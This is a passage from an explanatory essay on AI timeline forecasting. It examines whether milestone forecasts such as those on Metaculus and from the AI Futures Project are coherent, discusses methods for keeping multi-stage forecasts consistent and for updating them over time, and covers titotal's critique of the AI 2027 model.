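So the medians don't prove that anyone was incoherent. In this example the dependence is negative, since the earliest date for weak AGI has the longest gap and the latest date has the shortest. Independent stages with very long tails could also produce these medians, as with the stages of 1, 3 or 12 years. But if the date of weak AGI and the gap moved together perfectly, their medians would add, and general AI would have a median of June 2028.

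Some negative dependence is plausible between the date of weak AGI and the wait for general AI. Weak AGI might come early because language models improved quickly, while the robotics that Metaculus requires for general AI took much longer. Or weak AGI might come late because one requirement was hard to meet, after developers had solved most of the other problems. Negative dependence is a less natural assumption for superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, an early start tends to bring a fast takeoff, although Kokotajlo had doubts about that.

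Skew probably explains part of the mismatch. The Metaculus difference was 2.2 times the median gap, a somewhat higher ratio than in Davidson's model. But the Metaculus gap extended to superintelligence. If superintelligence comes after general AI, the median gap between weak and general AI can't be longer and may be shorter, which makes the ratio harder to explain by skew alone.

The definitions may matter more. Weak AGI has to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. General AI has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, among other things. Each list has requirements the other lacks, so the order of these two milestones isn't guaranteed. A superintelligence without a suitable robot might not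 count as general AI. The 26-month gap would then end before general AI arrived, and the forecasts wouldn't contradict each other. One person who compared the questions also couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI the third question used.

Different people may also have answered each question. If the same people answered all three, had the same weight in each, and were individually coherent, Metaculus's mixtures would be coherent too, because mixing only pools the scenarios each person considers possible. If different groups answered, the mixtures can contradict each other even when each person is coherent. For example, a question about the time to superintelligence may attract people who expect a very fast takeoff, while the question about general AI also attracts people who doubt that robots will improve soon.

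Even when the same people forecast both milestones, they can forget to update one of their forecasts. A forecast of a milestone's date becomes outdated just because time passes without the milestone arriving, but a forecast of the gap between two milestones does not. Metaculus gives recent forecasts the most weight, so a question that people update often may reflect this month's news while a rarely updated one still reflects last year's.

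The remaining possibility is that the forecasts really are incoherent. This would be unsurprising, because Metaculus is not a betting market, so nobody can correct the forecasts by collecting the sure profit in de Finetti's argument. But the different definitions and separate crowds are enough reason to expect a mismatch, and we can't tell from the medians how much of it comes from incoherence.

The rest of the curves could provide a real test of whether the forecasts contradict each other. Take the 75th percentile date for weak AGI and add the 75th percentile of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence always counts as general AI, then general AI must have at least a 50% chance of arriving by the resulting date, however the gap depends on when weak AGI arrives. Suppose the 75th percentiles had been January 2028 for weak AGI and 30 months for the gap. General AI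 would then need at least a 50% chance of arriving by July 2030, so a median of January 2031 would be a contradiction.

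## How are multi-stage forecasts kept consistent?

Forecasts for different milestones can contradict each other, mostly because people make them separately. A forecaster can use a method that rules out contradictions from the start, or make separate forecasts and adjust them afterwards to make them consistent.

### A date, then gaps

The simplest safe method is to forecast a date for the first milestone only, and a gap for each one after it:

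1. Give probabilities for the date of the first milestone.
2. For each of several possible dates, give probabilities for the length of the next gap, with no negative lengths.
3. Multiply the probability of each date by the probability of each gap that could follow it.
4. Use the resulting dates as the starting points for the next gap.

Suppose a forecaster gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2032. If it arrives in 2027, they think there is a 2/3 chance that TED-AI follows one year later and a 1/3 chance that it follows four years later. If it arrives in 2032, the chance of a one-year gap is 1/4.

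| Automated coder | Gap | TED-AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | 2028 | 40% |
| 2027 | 4 years | 2031 | 20% |
| 2032 | 1 year | 2033 | 10% |
| 2032 | 4 years | 2036 | 30% |

TED-AI can't come before the automated coder here, because no gap is negative. The table also includes the forecaster's belief that early arrival goes with fast takeoff.

Giving separate probabilities for each possible starting period requires many judgements. Five milestones have four gaps, so three starting periods per gap would require twelve sets of probabilities. Most forecasters give one set per gap, which assumes that the starting date makes no difference.

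The method also needs milestones whose order is certain, so it doesn't work for Metaculus's weak AGI and general AI, since either could come first. The distribution for the gap between two milestones must allow for one system reaching both at once and for progress stopping permanently between them, and a lognormal distribution allows for neither.

### The takeoff model behind AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecasts used a version of this method with two separate models. The timelines model gave a date for the superhuman coder, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated the three gaps between milestones from there to superintelligence. One of these milestones was the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over a company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median researcher.

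For each gap, they followed these steps:

1. Estimate how long humans alone would take to cross it, without any extra computing power.
2. Estimate how much AI speeds up research on algorithms at the start and at the end of the gap.
3. Let the speed-up grow exponentially from the first value to the second, and work out the calendar time.

A simulation then repeated this with random draws of the human-only times. These are the inputs and the median results:

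| Gap | Time with humans alone (80% interval) | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5–10), or zero with 15% probability | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to SIAR | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The 15% covers the possibility that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that humans would need 10 years of research to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best one, which raises total research 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The jump from there to a SIAR is twice as large on a logarithmic scale as the jump from median to best, so total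 research must grow by a further factor of 1.5², to about 34 years, which is 19 more. If the step from median to best took 25 years instead of 5, the same formula would give almost 400 years.

One can reproduce the calendar times by letting the speed-up grow with the share of the gap already crossed. If humans alone would take H years, and the speed-up grows from m₀ to m₁, then:

- calendar time = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

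For the second gap, this is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.3 years. The model used fixed values for the speed-ups, although the two methods that Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted most for estimating the 25 gave 90% intervals of 8 to 139 and 5 to 112. If the speed-up grew from 8 to 80, the second gap would take 11 months instead of less than four.

The three median calendar times add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder, because the median of a sum generally isn't the sum of the medians.

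That median date was April 2028, eight months before Lifland's median for the superhuman coder in the timelines model. The takeoff date could be earlier because it was conditional on a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario. Two unconditional forecasts could not be in this order. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated the gaps between milestones for only that starting date.

To forecast superintelligence without assuming that takeoff starts in 2027, a reader would have to decide how takeoff would differ if it began in 2030 or 2040. Reusing the gaps for a 2027 takeoff would ignore any growth in computing power between 2027 and the later start. The takeoff model also left out growth in computing power during takeoff.

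The two models also used different speed-ups for the arrival of the superhuman coder. The timelines model had a median of 8.5 for Lifland, while the takeoff model started from 5. This may be because the takeoff forecast was closer to Kokotajlo's views than to Lifland's. Starting from 8.5 would shorten the first gap by only about a month.

A more serious mismatch concerned diminishing returns. The takeoff model assumed that software improvements get harder to find, but according to the AI Futures Project, the timelines model implicitly assumed that they don't, and its creators hadn't noticed. In the combined forecast, progress therefore became harder only after the superhuman coder arrived.

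### One model for every milestone

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both models with one set of formulas that covers the present day to superintelligence. Each simulation run draws its inputs once, then tracks computing power, human labour, coding ability and research taste through all the milestones. Takeoff starts from the conditions on the day the automated coder arrives, so no one has to join two forecasts by hand.

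In a simulation such as Davidson's takeoff model, every run gives a date for each milestone, so the forecasts can't contradict one another. The model's inputs also determine how the gaps between milestones depend on the starting date, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate separate gaps for every starting date.

Correcting the treatment of diminishing returns and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before the superhuman coder arrives made the forecast date for that milestone about two years later. The new model's typical takeoff was slower than the old model's, but it still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. It gave less probability than the old model to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. A run in which software progress stalls can still reach superintelligence because computing power keeps growing.

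The drawback of a single model is that one mistake can affect every milestone. Until August 2026, for example, every run left out the time companies need to train a model with new algorithms before benefiting from them. Adding it made takeoff somewhat slower. The model is also weaker for later milestones, because the AI Futures Project translates AI's research abilities into general abilities only very roughly. The dates for TED-AI and superintelligence can't contradict the date for the automated coder, but they depend on that rough translation.

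Adjusting a model's results by hand can bring back the problem of joining separate forecasts. In December 2025, Lifland moved his date for the automated coder later than the model's, giving a 50% chance that it would arrive by mid-2032. He also raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Together, the 50% and 60% figures imply only that the chance of superintelligence by mid-2035 is at least 10%. The actual chance depends on how often short gaps follow early dates, which the adjusted figures don't specify.

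### Reweighting the runs

When a forecaster disagrees with a model about the first milestone, they can keep the link between dates and gaps by changing how much each run counts:

1. Group the runs by the date of the first milestone.
2. Divide the forecaster's probability for each group by the model's.
3. Give every run in the group the result as its weight.
4. Recalculate the probabilities for all later milestones with these weights.

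Suppose a model produces ten runs with the same proportions as the earlier example. Six runs reach the automated coder in 2027. Of these, four have a one-year gap before TED-AI and two have a four-year gap. The other four runs reach the automated coder in 2032. Of these, one has a one-year gap and three have a four-year gap.

A second forecaster gives 2027 only a 40% chance. Each early run then gets a weight of 40/60, or 0.67, and each late run a weight of 60/40, or 1.5. The last column of this table shows what happens if the forecaster instead combines the new dates with the model's gaps as if the two were independent:

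| Chance of TED-AI | Original model | Reweighted runs | Independent gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| By 2031 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| By 2033 | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| By 2036 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Half of the ten runs have a one-year gap, so the independent method gives a chance of 40% × 1/2 = 20% by 2028. But two thirds of the early runs have a one-year gap, so the correct figure is 40% × 2/3 = 27%. The independent method overestimates the chance by 2033 because it assigns too many short gaps to late coders.

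When Halstead used this method in August 2026, it nearly doubled the weight of runs in which the automated coder arrived after January 2035 or never arrived.

Reweighting can't create a kind of future that the model never produced, and it works badly when the model produced only a few examples of one. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 runs reach the automated coder after 2060, and a forecaster gives that period a 10% chance. Each of those runs then counts 50 times as much as before, and 20 runs determine what takeoff looks like in a tenth of the forecast's probability.

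Reweighting also assumes, less obviously, that the forecaster's reasons for expecting a late date don't affect the gap in some other way. In the model, a run may be late because computing power grew slowly, but one of Lifland's reasons for a later date, a possible shortage of training data, lay outside the model. Such a shortage might continue and slow takeoff too, or researchers might have to solve it before they could build an automated coder. The reweighted runs include only the kinds of delay in the model, and takeoffs after those delays may not resemble takeoffs after a data shortage.

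### Changing the gaps inside the runs

Forecasters who also disagree with a model's gaps between milestones can change them one run at a time. Halstead's random cap on the time from the automated coder to TED-AI, mentioned earlier, was one such change. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, which lengthened any shorter takeoff to six months, because he thought real research probably has sequential steps that the model leaves out.

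Together, the two changes lengthen some very short takeoffs and shorten some very long ones. A three-month takeoff has a one-in-four chance of becoming six months. A 20-year takeoff has equal chances of becoming 2, 5 or 10 years or staying at 20. A one-year takeoff never changes. In the ten-run example, the cap shortens a quarter of the four-year gaps to two years, which raises the reweighted chance of TED-AI by 2034 from 55% to 66%.

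TED-AI still never comes before the automated coder, because every edited gap is zero or more. Editing the published percentiles directly can break this order. For example, a forecast might have a median of 2030 for the automated coder and 2032 for TED-AI. If a forecaster worried about training data moves only the first median, to 2033, the TED-AI median falls a year before the automated coder median, which is impossible if TED-AI never comes first.

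Other edits are coherent but probably not what the forecaster means. If the automated coder has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and TED-AI has a 45% chance, there is a 15% chance that takeoff will be under way at that point, with the automated coder here but not TED-AI. Lowering only the automated coder's figure to 46% would cut that chance to 1%.

Editing runs can still put milestones in the wrong order. Suppose a run has an automated coder in 2030, a superhuman AI researcher in 2034 and TED-AI in 2038. Capping the takeoff from automated coder to TED-AI at two years moves TED-AI to 2032, before the superhuman AI researcher, even though an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should also match them at AI research. Shortening both parts of the takeoff in proportion keeps the milestones in order and puts the superhuman AI researcher in 2031. A minimum takeoff length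 can similarly move TED-AI past superintelligence, which may then have to move later too.

### Finding the nearest coherent forecast

Sometimes only the separate forecasts exist, with no runs behind them. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi considered how to revise such forecasts in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006). Their solution, the coherent approximation principle, replaces the stated probabilities with the coherent ones that are closest to them. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) describes the idea as "minimal mutilation". If p̂ is a stated probability and p is its replacement, one chooses the replacements to minimize

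- the sum of (p − p̂)² over every forecaster and every event

while keeping all the replacements coherent.

The forecaster in the betting example gave TED-AI a 30% chance by 2030 and superintelligence 40%. The nearest coherent pair is 35% for both. With more milestones, repairing one pair can break another. For example, a forecaster might give an automated coder a 35% chance by some date, a superhuman AI researcher 30% and TED-AI 45%. Averaging the last two makes both 37.5%, which is more than the 35% for the automated coder. Averaging the first two then makes both 36.25%, which puts the superhuman AI researcher below TED-AI again. Repeating these steps brings all three towards 36.7%.

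*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues) uses this kind of repeated local repair to speed up the method for large panels. The general problem is very hard to compute, because 40 yes-or-no events can have about a trillion combinations of outcomes. Milestones with a fixed order are much easier, because five of them have only six possible states at any date, from none reached to all five reached.

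The method can also handle forecasters who skip questions, which simple averaging can't do reliably. Predd and colleagues give an example with three experts who are each coherent but skip one question. Averaging their answers gives one event a 10% chance, but gives a 20% chance that both it and another event happen. Predd and colleagues developed the approach further in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), which reports gains in accuracy on real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* extends it to forecasters who differ in credibility.

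People often contradict themselves when they forecast linked events. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but their answers were close to a coherent set of probabilities.

Moving to the nearest coherent set always reduces the total squared error, whatever happens. But the reduction can be tiny, as it is in two of the three possible outcomes for the forecaster who gave 30% and 40%:

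| Outcome by 2030 | Squared error of 30% and 40% | Squared error of 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Only TED-AI arrives | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Both arrive | 0.850 | 0.845 |

If neither milestone arrived, someone who had given both a 10% chance would have an error of only 0.02. The repair removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show whether AI progress will be fast or slow. It can even make one of the forecasts worse, because if neither milestone arrives, the original 30% for TED-AI was better than 35%.

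Adjusting inconsistent forecasts to make them coherent can also hide a disagreement that needs an explanation. The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced conflicting 20-year probabilities of 35% for HLMI and 12% for full automation. The nearest coherent answer is about 28% for both, which is closer to the HLMI figure because more than twice as many people answered that question. But neither group's average was close to 28%, and if the two groups understood the questions differently, adjusting the numbers doesn't resolve that.

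### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Language models can now answer hundreds of linked forecasting questions, so researchers can measure how often the answers conflict and whether fixing the conflicts helps. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts against ten rules of probability. One is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, the same rule as the order test for milestones. Another is the chain rule for two events.

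A violation counted as serious if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, OpenAI's o1-mini seriously violated the first rule in 27% of cases and the chain rule in 41%. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite were seriously inconsistent in 58% of cases.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Violations of the chain rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the Metaculus and Manifold questions, and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. But for violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. Better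 models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy, and the study covered only a small selection of models.

A more direct test is to make a model more consistent and see whether it becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompted a model with linked questions and adjusted the answers until no one could make a sure profit by betting against them. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. They note that a model that answers 50% to every question would pass three of the ten checks.

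Training for accuracy may work better. Isaiah Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting outcomes correctly. Its forecasts also became more consistent, although the reward did not include consistency.

Later tests gave differing results on how consistent language models are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were very consistent when one outcome implied another, such as bitcoin ending the year above $220,000 and above $200,000. These were possible outcomes of a single event, and a model given them side by side can easily put them in order. Paleka and colleagues asked about each event separately, which is closer to how people usually forecast AI milestones.

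Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, also asked separate questions, about stock returns. They calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against each of 15 models. It ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, while the models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. The more consistent models were again usually more accurate, though Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is not the same as accuracy. Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced more contradictions, and so did adding a relevant news headline.

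The most promising repair so far uses the reasons behind the forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search for news. For each question, they generated related ones, including the opposite event and a chain of events that imply one another. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts together with the reasoning for each, and to revise them. These are the changes compared with the original forecasts:

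| Method | Brier score | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation but helped accuracy the least, and one of them reduced it. Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than either method, but left about half of the violations in place. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, the improvement in its Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

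These questions had answers within months, and no one can yet run the same test on forecasts of superintelligence. But it makes sense that the reasoning would matter for them too. If someone gives TED-AI 30% and superintelligence 40%, arithmetic alone can only move both numbers to a value in between. The forecaster may be able to say that the 40% was a quick guess or an old figure they forgot to update, in which case it should come down to 30% or less and the 30% for TED-AI can stay.

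## How should the ranges move over time, and how have they held up?

Even a coherent forecast becomes outdated if nobody revises it, because each month without AGI rules out some dates in its range. Forecasters also change their ranges when they see new evidence or rebuild their models. Readers need to separate these causes to judge a revision.

### When the milestone hasn't arrived

The rule for elapsed time is to drop the dates that have passed and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100% again. If the old forecast gave a chance p of arrival by now, then:

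- new chance of arrival by date t = (old chance by t − p) / (1 − p)
- new median = the date at which the old chance was (1 + p)/2

Take the earlier example of a lognormal wait with a median of 6 years and an 80% interval from 2 to 18. It gives a 21% chance of arrival within three years. If three years pass without the milestone, the new median is the old 60.5th percentile, which is 7.5 years from the start. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, with all percentiles in years from the original forecast:

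| Years without arrival | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median wait still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 20 | 4.5 years |
| 6 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 25 | 4.7 years |
| 10 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 31 | 5.3 years |

If the milestone hasn't arrived after three years, the median moves 1.5 years later. This doesn't mean the forecast was wrong, since it gave a 79% chance that the milestone would take longer than three years. Leaving the median at 6 years would be a mistake. The remaining wait shrinks at first and then grows, because the longer the milestone takes to arrive, the more likely it is to be a very hard case in the tail.

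This slippage is compatible with the rule that a coherent forecaster's probabilities don't change on average. In the example, the chance of arrival within 6 years starts at 50%. Three years later, there is a 21% chance that the milestone has arrived, which raises the probability to 100%, and a 79% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to 37%. The weighted average is still 50%. The mean date also stays the same on average, but until the milestone arrives, people see only the later dates.

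A forecaster can know in advance that their median will probably move later, because the rule does not apply to medians. But someone who expects their probabilities to rise on average should raise them immediately. Kokotajlo may have broken this rule in December 2025. He wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and expected his next revision to go that way, but he left his median unchanged. He could defend this if he meant only that he was more likely to move the date earlier than later, and that a move later would be larger.

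### Learning from failure so far

The rescaling rule needs an initial forecast. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, built one from little more than the fact that people had been trying to create AGI since 1956 without success. In its simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure is evidence that the chance is low. If the chance in the first year was 1/X, then after n years of failure:

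- chance of success in the next year = 1 / (n + X)
- chance of success within the next m years = m / (n + m + X − 1)

With X = 2, this is Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, which nobody should have assigned. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowers the 20% chance to 16/379, or about 4%.

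Six more years without AGI hardly change the estimate of a forecaster who initially expected it to take centuries. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives in the following 16 years is 16/385, which is still about 4%.

Davidson also counted trials by growth in the number of researcher-years or in computing power instead of by calendar years. These inputs were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials, and the central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. He then combined the versions, giving more weight to those that had given a higher chance of no AGI by now. For example, if two versions start with equal weights and give a 50% and a 25% chance of no AGI by now, their new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The possibility that AGI will never arrive also gains weight, because under it the chance of no AGI by now was 100%.

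His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. He also tried a version in which AGI requires several achievements in sequence. This made early success much less likely but hardly changed the figure for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many of the achievements researchers had already completed.

This model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. That was a reasonable starting point in 2021, but what today's systems can do is far stronger evidence than a few more years without AGI.

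### When the first stage is late

A delay in the first milestone should usually affect the later ones too. In the ten-run example, the automated coder had a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2032. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, only the 2032 runs remain:

| | Mean date for the automated coder | Mean gap | Mean date for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2029 | 2.5 years | 2031.5 |
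| After 2027 passes without a coder | 2032 | 3.25 years | 2035.25 |

In this example, TED-AI moves by nine months more than the automated coder because the gap between them is longer when the coder arrives later. If the gap did not depend on the coder's date, both milestones would move by three years. If the gap were shorter when the coder arrived later, TED-AI would move by less than three years.

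If someone moved the automated coder to 2032 but left TED-AI at 2031.5, the mean gap would be minus six months. A smaller adjustment is easy to miss because the dates stay in the right order while the gap shrinks for no stated reason.

There can be good reasons for the gap to shrink. According to an AI Futures Project post by Lifland, his median for the automated coder in January 2026 was about 1.5 years later than his model's, but his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it ignored the automation of hardware research and the wider economy. This was a judgement about the gap itself, so the two adjustments don't conflict.

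### Time, evidence or a new model?

Time passing without the predicted event can only move a forecast later, so a move to an earlier date must come from new evidence or a change of method. The largest revisions of recent years have been to earlier dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by Toby Ord, reproduces a graph by 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years.

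Moves to later dates are harder to interpret. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. With a long enough tail, the 11 months that passed could explain the whole shift, so it isn't necessarily bad news for AI progress.

Suppose the wait was lognormal with a median of 20 months in August 2025. If its 80% interval ran from 7 months to 5 years, 11 months without arrival would move the median date only 6 months later. If the interval ran from 3.5 months to almost 10 years, the same 11 months would move it the full 16. The medians don't show which interval is closer to the truth.

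The AI Futures Project has published a longer history of medians for AGI, with reasons for most of the changes:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
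| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave by 2040. Some of his later statements were about other events, such as the automation of remote jobs.

Kokotajlo's median was between four and five years away at the end of 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. A forecast that stays the same distance ahead can suggest persistent optimism, but a coherent forecaster would also report one if they gave AGI the same chance of arriving in every future year. Kokotajlo did have specific reasons for his revisions, though. In early 2025 he moved to 2028 mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him.

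Lifland's median was 2035 in mid-2024, fell to 2031 by April 2025, and returned to 2035 by November. Much of this movement came from changes to his own models. The median fell partly because of early versions of the AI 2027 timelines model and higher RE-Bench scores than he expected. It rose again after corrections to that model, evidence that AI might be slowing programmers down, and early results from the model that replaced it.

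In 2026 the forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The first reason Kokotajlo and colleagues list is a switch to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements. In August, Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027, after the group added the methods based on uplift and revenue and reconsidered several inputs.

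Elapsed time had little to do with these changes. In December, Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026. If we treat that as his chance of an automated coder, the lack of one by August would have moved his median later, to the old 54th percentile at most. New evidence and new methods must have moved it earlier by slightly more than the two-year shift in the published dates.

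The group changed its data and its methods at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A forecaster can separate the two effects by running the old model on the new data, which shows the effect of the data, and then running the new model on the same data, which shows the effect of the model.

### Did the old ranges allow for a better model?

The revision of December 2025 is the best documented. With median inputs, the old time-horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if the horizon's doublings got faster, and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger difference of about five years roughly like this:

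| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came directly from observing that the time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from rethinking how AI progress works. The second row includes the mistaken assumption about diminishing returns and the coding error, both mentioned earlier. The coding error explains only half of the excess speed-up in the old model's intermediate years. The other half came from an optimistic method of interpolating between the present and the superhuman coder.

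In one sense, the old range was wide enough. Lifland's 80% interval from the April 2025 model ran from 2025 to 2039, and the new median of about 2032 falls near the middle of it. Allowing for a five-year modelling error would not have widened the range dramatically. If the original range is 7 years either way, the modelling error is 5 years either way, and the two are independent and normally distributed, the combined range is √(7² + 5²), or about 8.6 years either way.

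The probabilities for early dates held up less well. The old model gave a 50% chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before its median date, and the new model gives 9% for the same date. The fall alone doesn't prove that the old forecast was incoherent, because a coherent probability can fall from 50% to 9% in up to 55% of cases if it rises to 100% in the rest. But this fall came almost entirely from the forecasters' own corrections, which the old model's range had not allowed for.

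The late end of the range was even less stable, since Lifland's revision in May 2025 had already moved it to 2052. These late dates require extrapolating trends for decades, and the AI Futures Project says it "wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating this trend for thirty years". Its rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it has so far, and the time horizon trend has lasted less than a decade.

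### titotal's critique and the reply

A critique by titotal in June 2025 made public many of the problems with the AI 2027 timelines model. Lifland replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

titotal's main target was the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because it reaches infinity within four years almost regardless of where it starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still in 2026, although its median moved to 2035. titotal found the arguments for this curve weak and pointed out that the model treated the 10% as certain.

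Lifland conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended the idea behind it. He argued that an AI that can do 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills to do 1,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require many. He had already published a version of the model in which the 10% varied. The two still disagreed about whether a forecast should include an effect like this before anyone has measured it.

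titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3–30%. Lifland replied that they hadn't looked into this part closely and that the speed-up seemed reasonable intuitively. This criticism has held up best, since the group later found that its model had greatly overstated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder.

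A third dispute was about RE-Bench. The write-up presented a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own dates for saturation. When titotal fitted the curve without a fixed ceiling, it levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. Lifland answered that a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when human reference solutions score 1.0, and that forecasters should be free to adjust a fit using their judgement. He agreed that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

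He fully accepted two smaller points, that a graph the team had shared publicly did not represent the model's typical path and that one of the arguments for faster doublings supported slower ones.

titotal's broader complaint was that the model had far too many inputs for 11 data points. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that one could defend as fitting METR's measurements, without endorsing any of them. These are the dates at which they reach each forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder:

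| Curve for the time horizon | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

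The dates in the first row have already passed without a superhuman coder. Lifland responded to the general complaint by arguing that a forecaster should make a best guess about every important factor, and that theirs was still the "least bad" model available. titotal replied in effect that plans shouldn't depend on any model this weak. Both can be right, because the best available model can still be too unreliable for a particular decision.

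Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move the group's median significantly, then edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. A longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, puts the effect of the main correction at about nine months and maintains that the problems don't make the model "bad". Even after Lifland's revisions in May, the model's versions gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The critique therefore did more to weaken the case for the model's precise dates than to show that an early arrival was implausible.

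### A model with eight inputs

The change in length from one doubling to the next, the input titotal criticised most, remained important in the new AI Futures Model. In Kwa's note for METR, changing this input could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching from accelerating to steady growth in the time horizon delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubled steadily every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

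Kwa's own model avoids the time horizon. Its two main equations are:

- research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ
- yearly growth rate of software efficiency = research output / S^β

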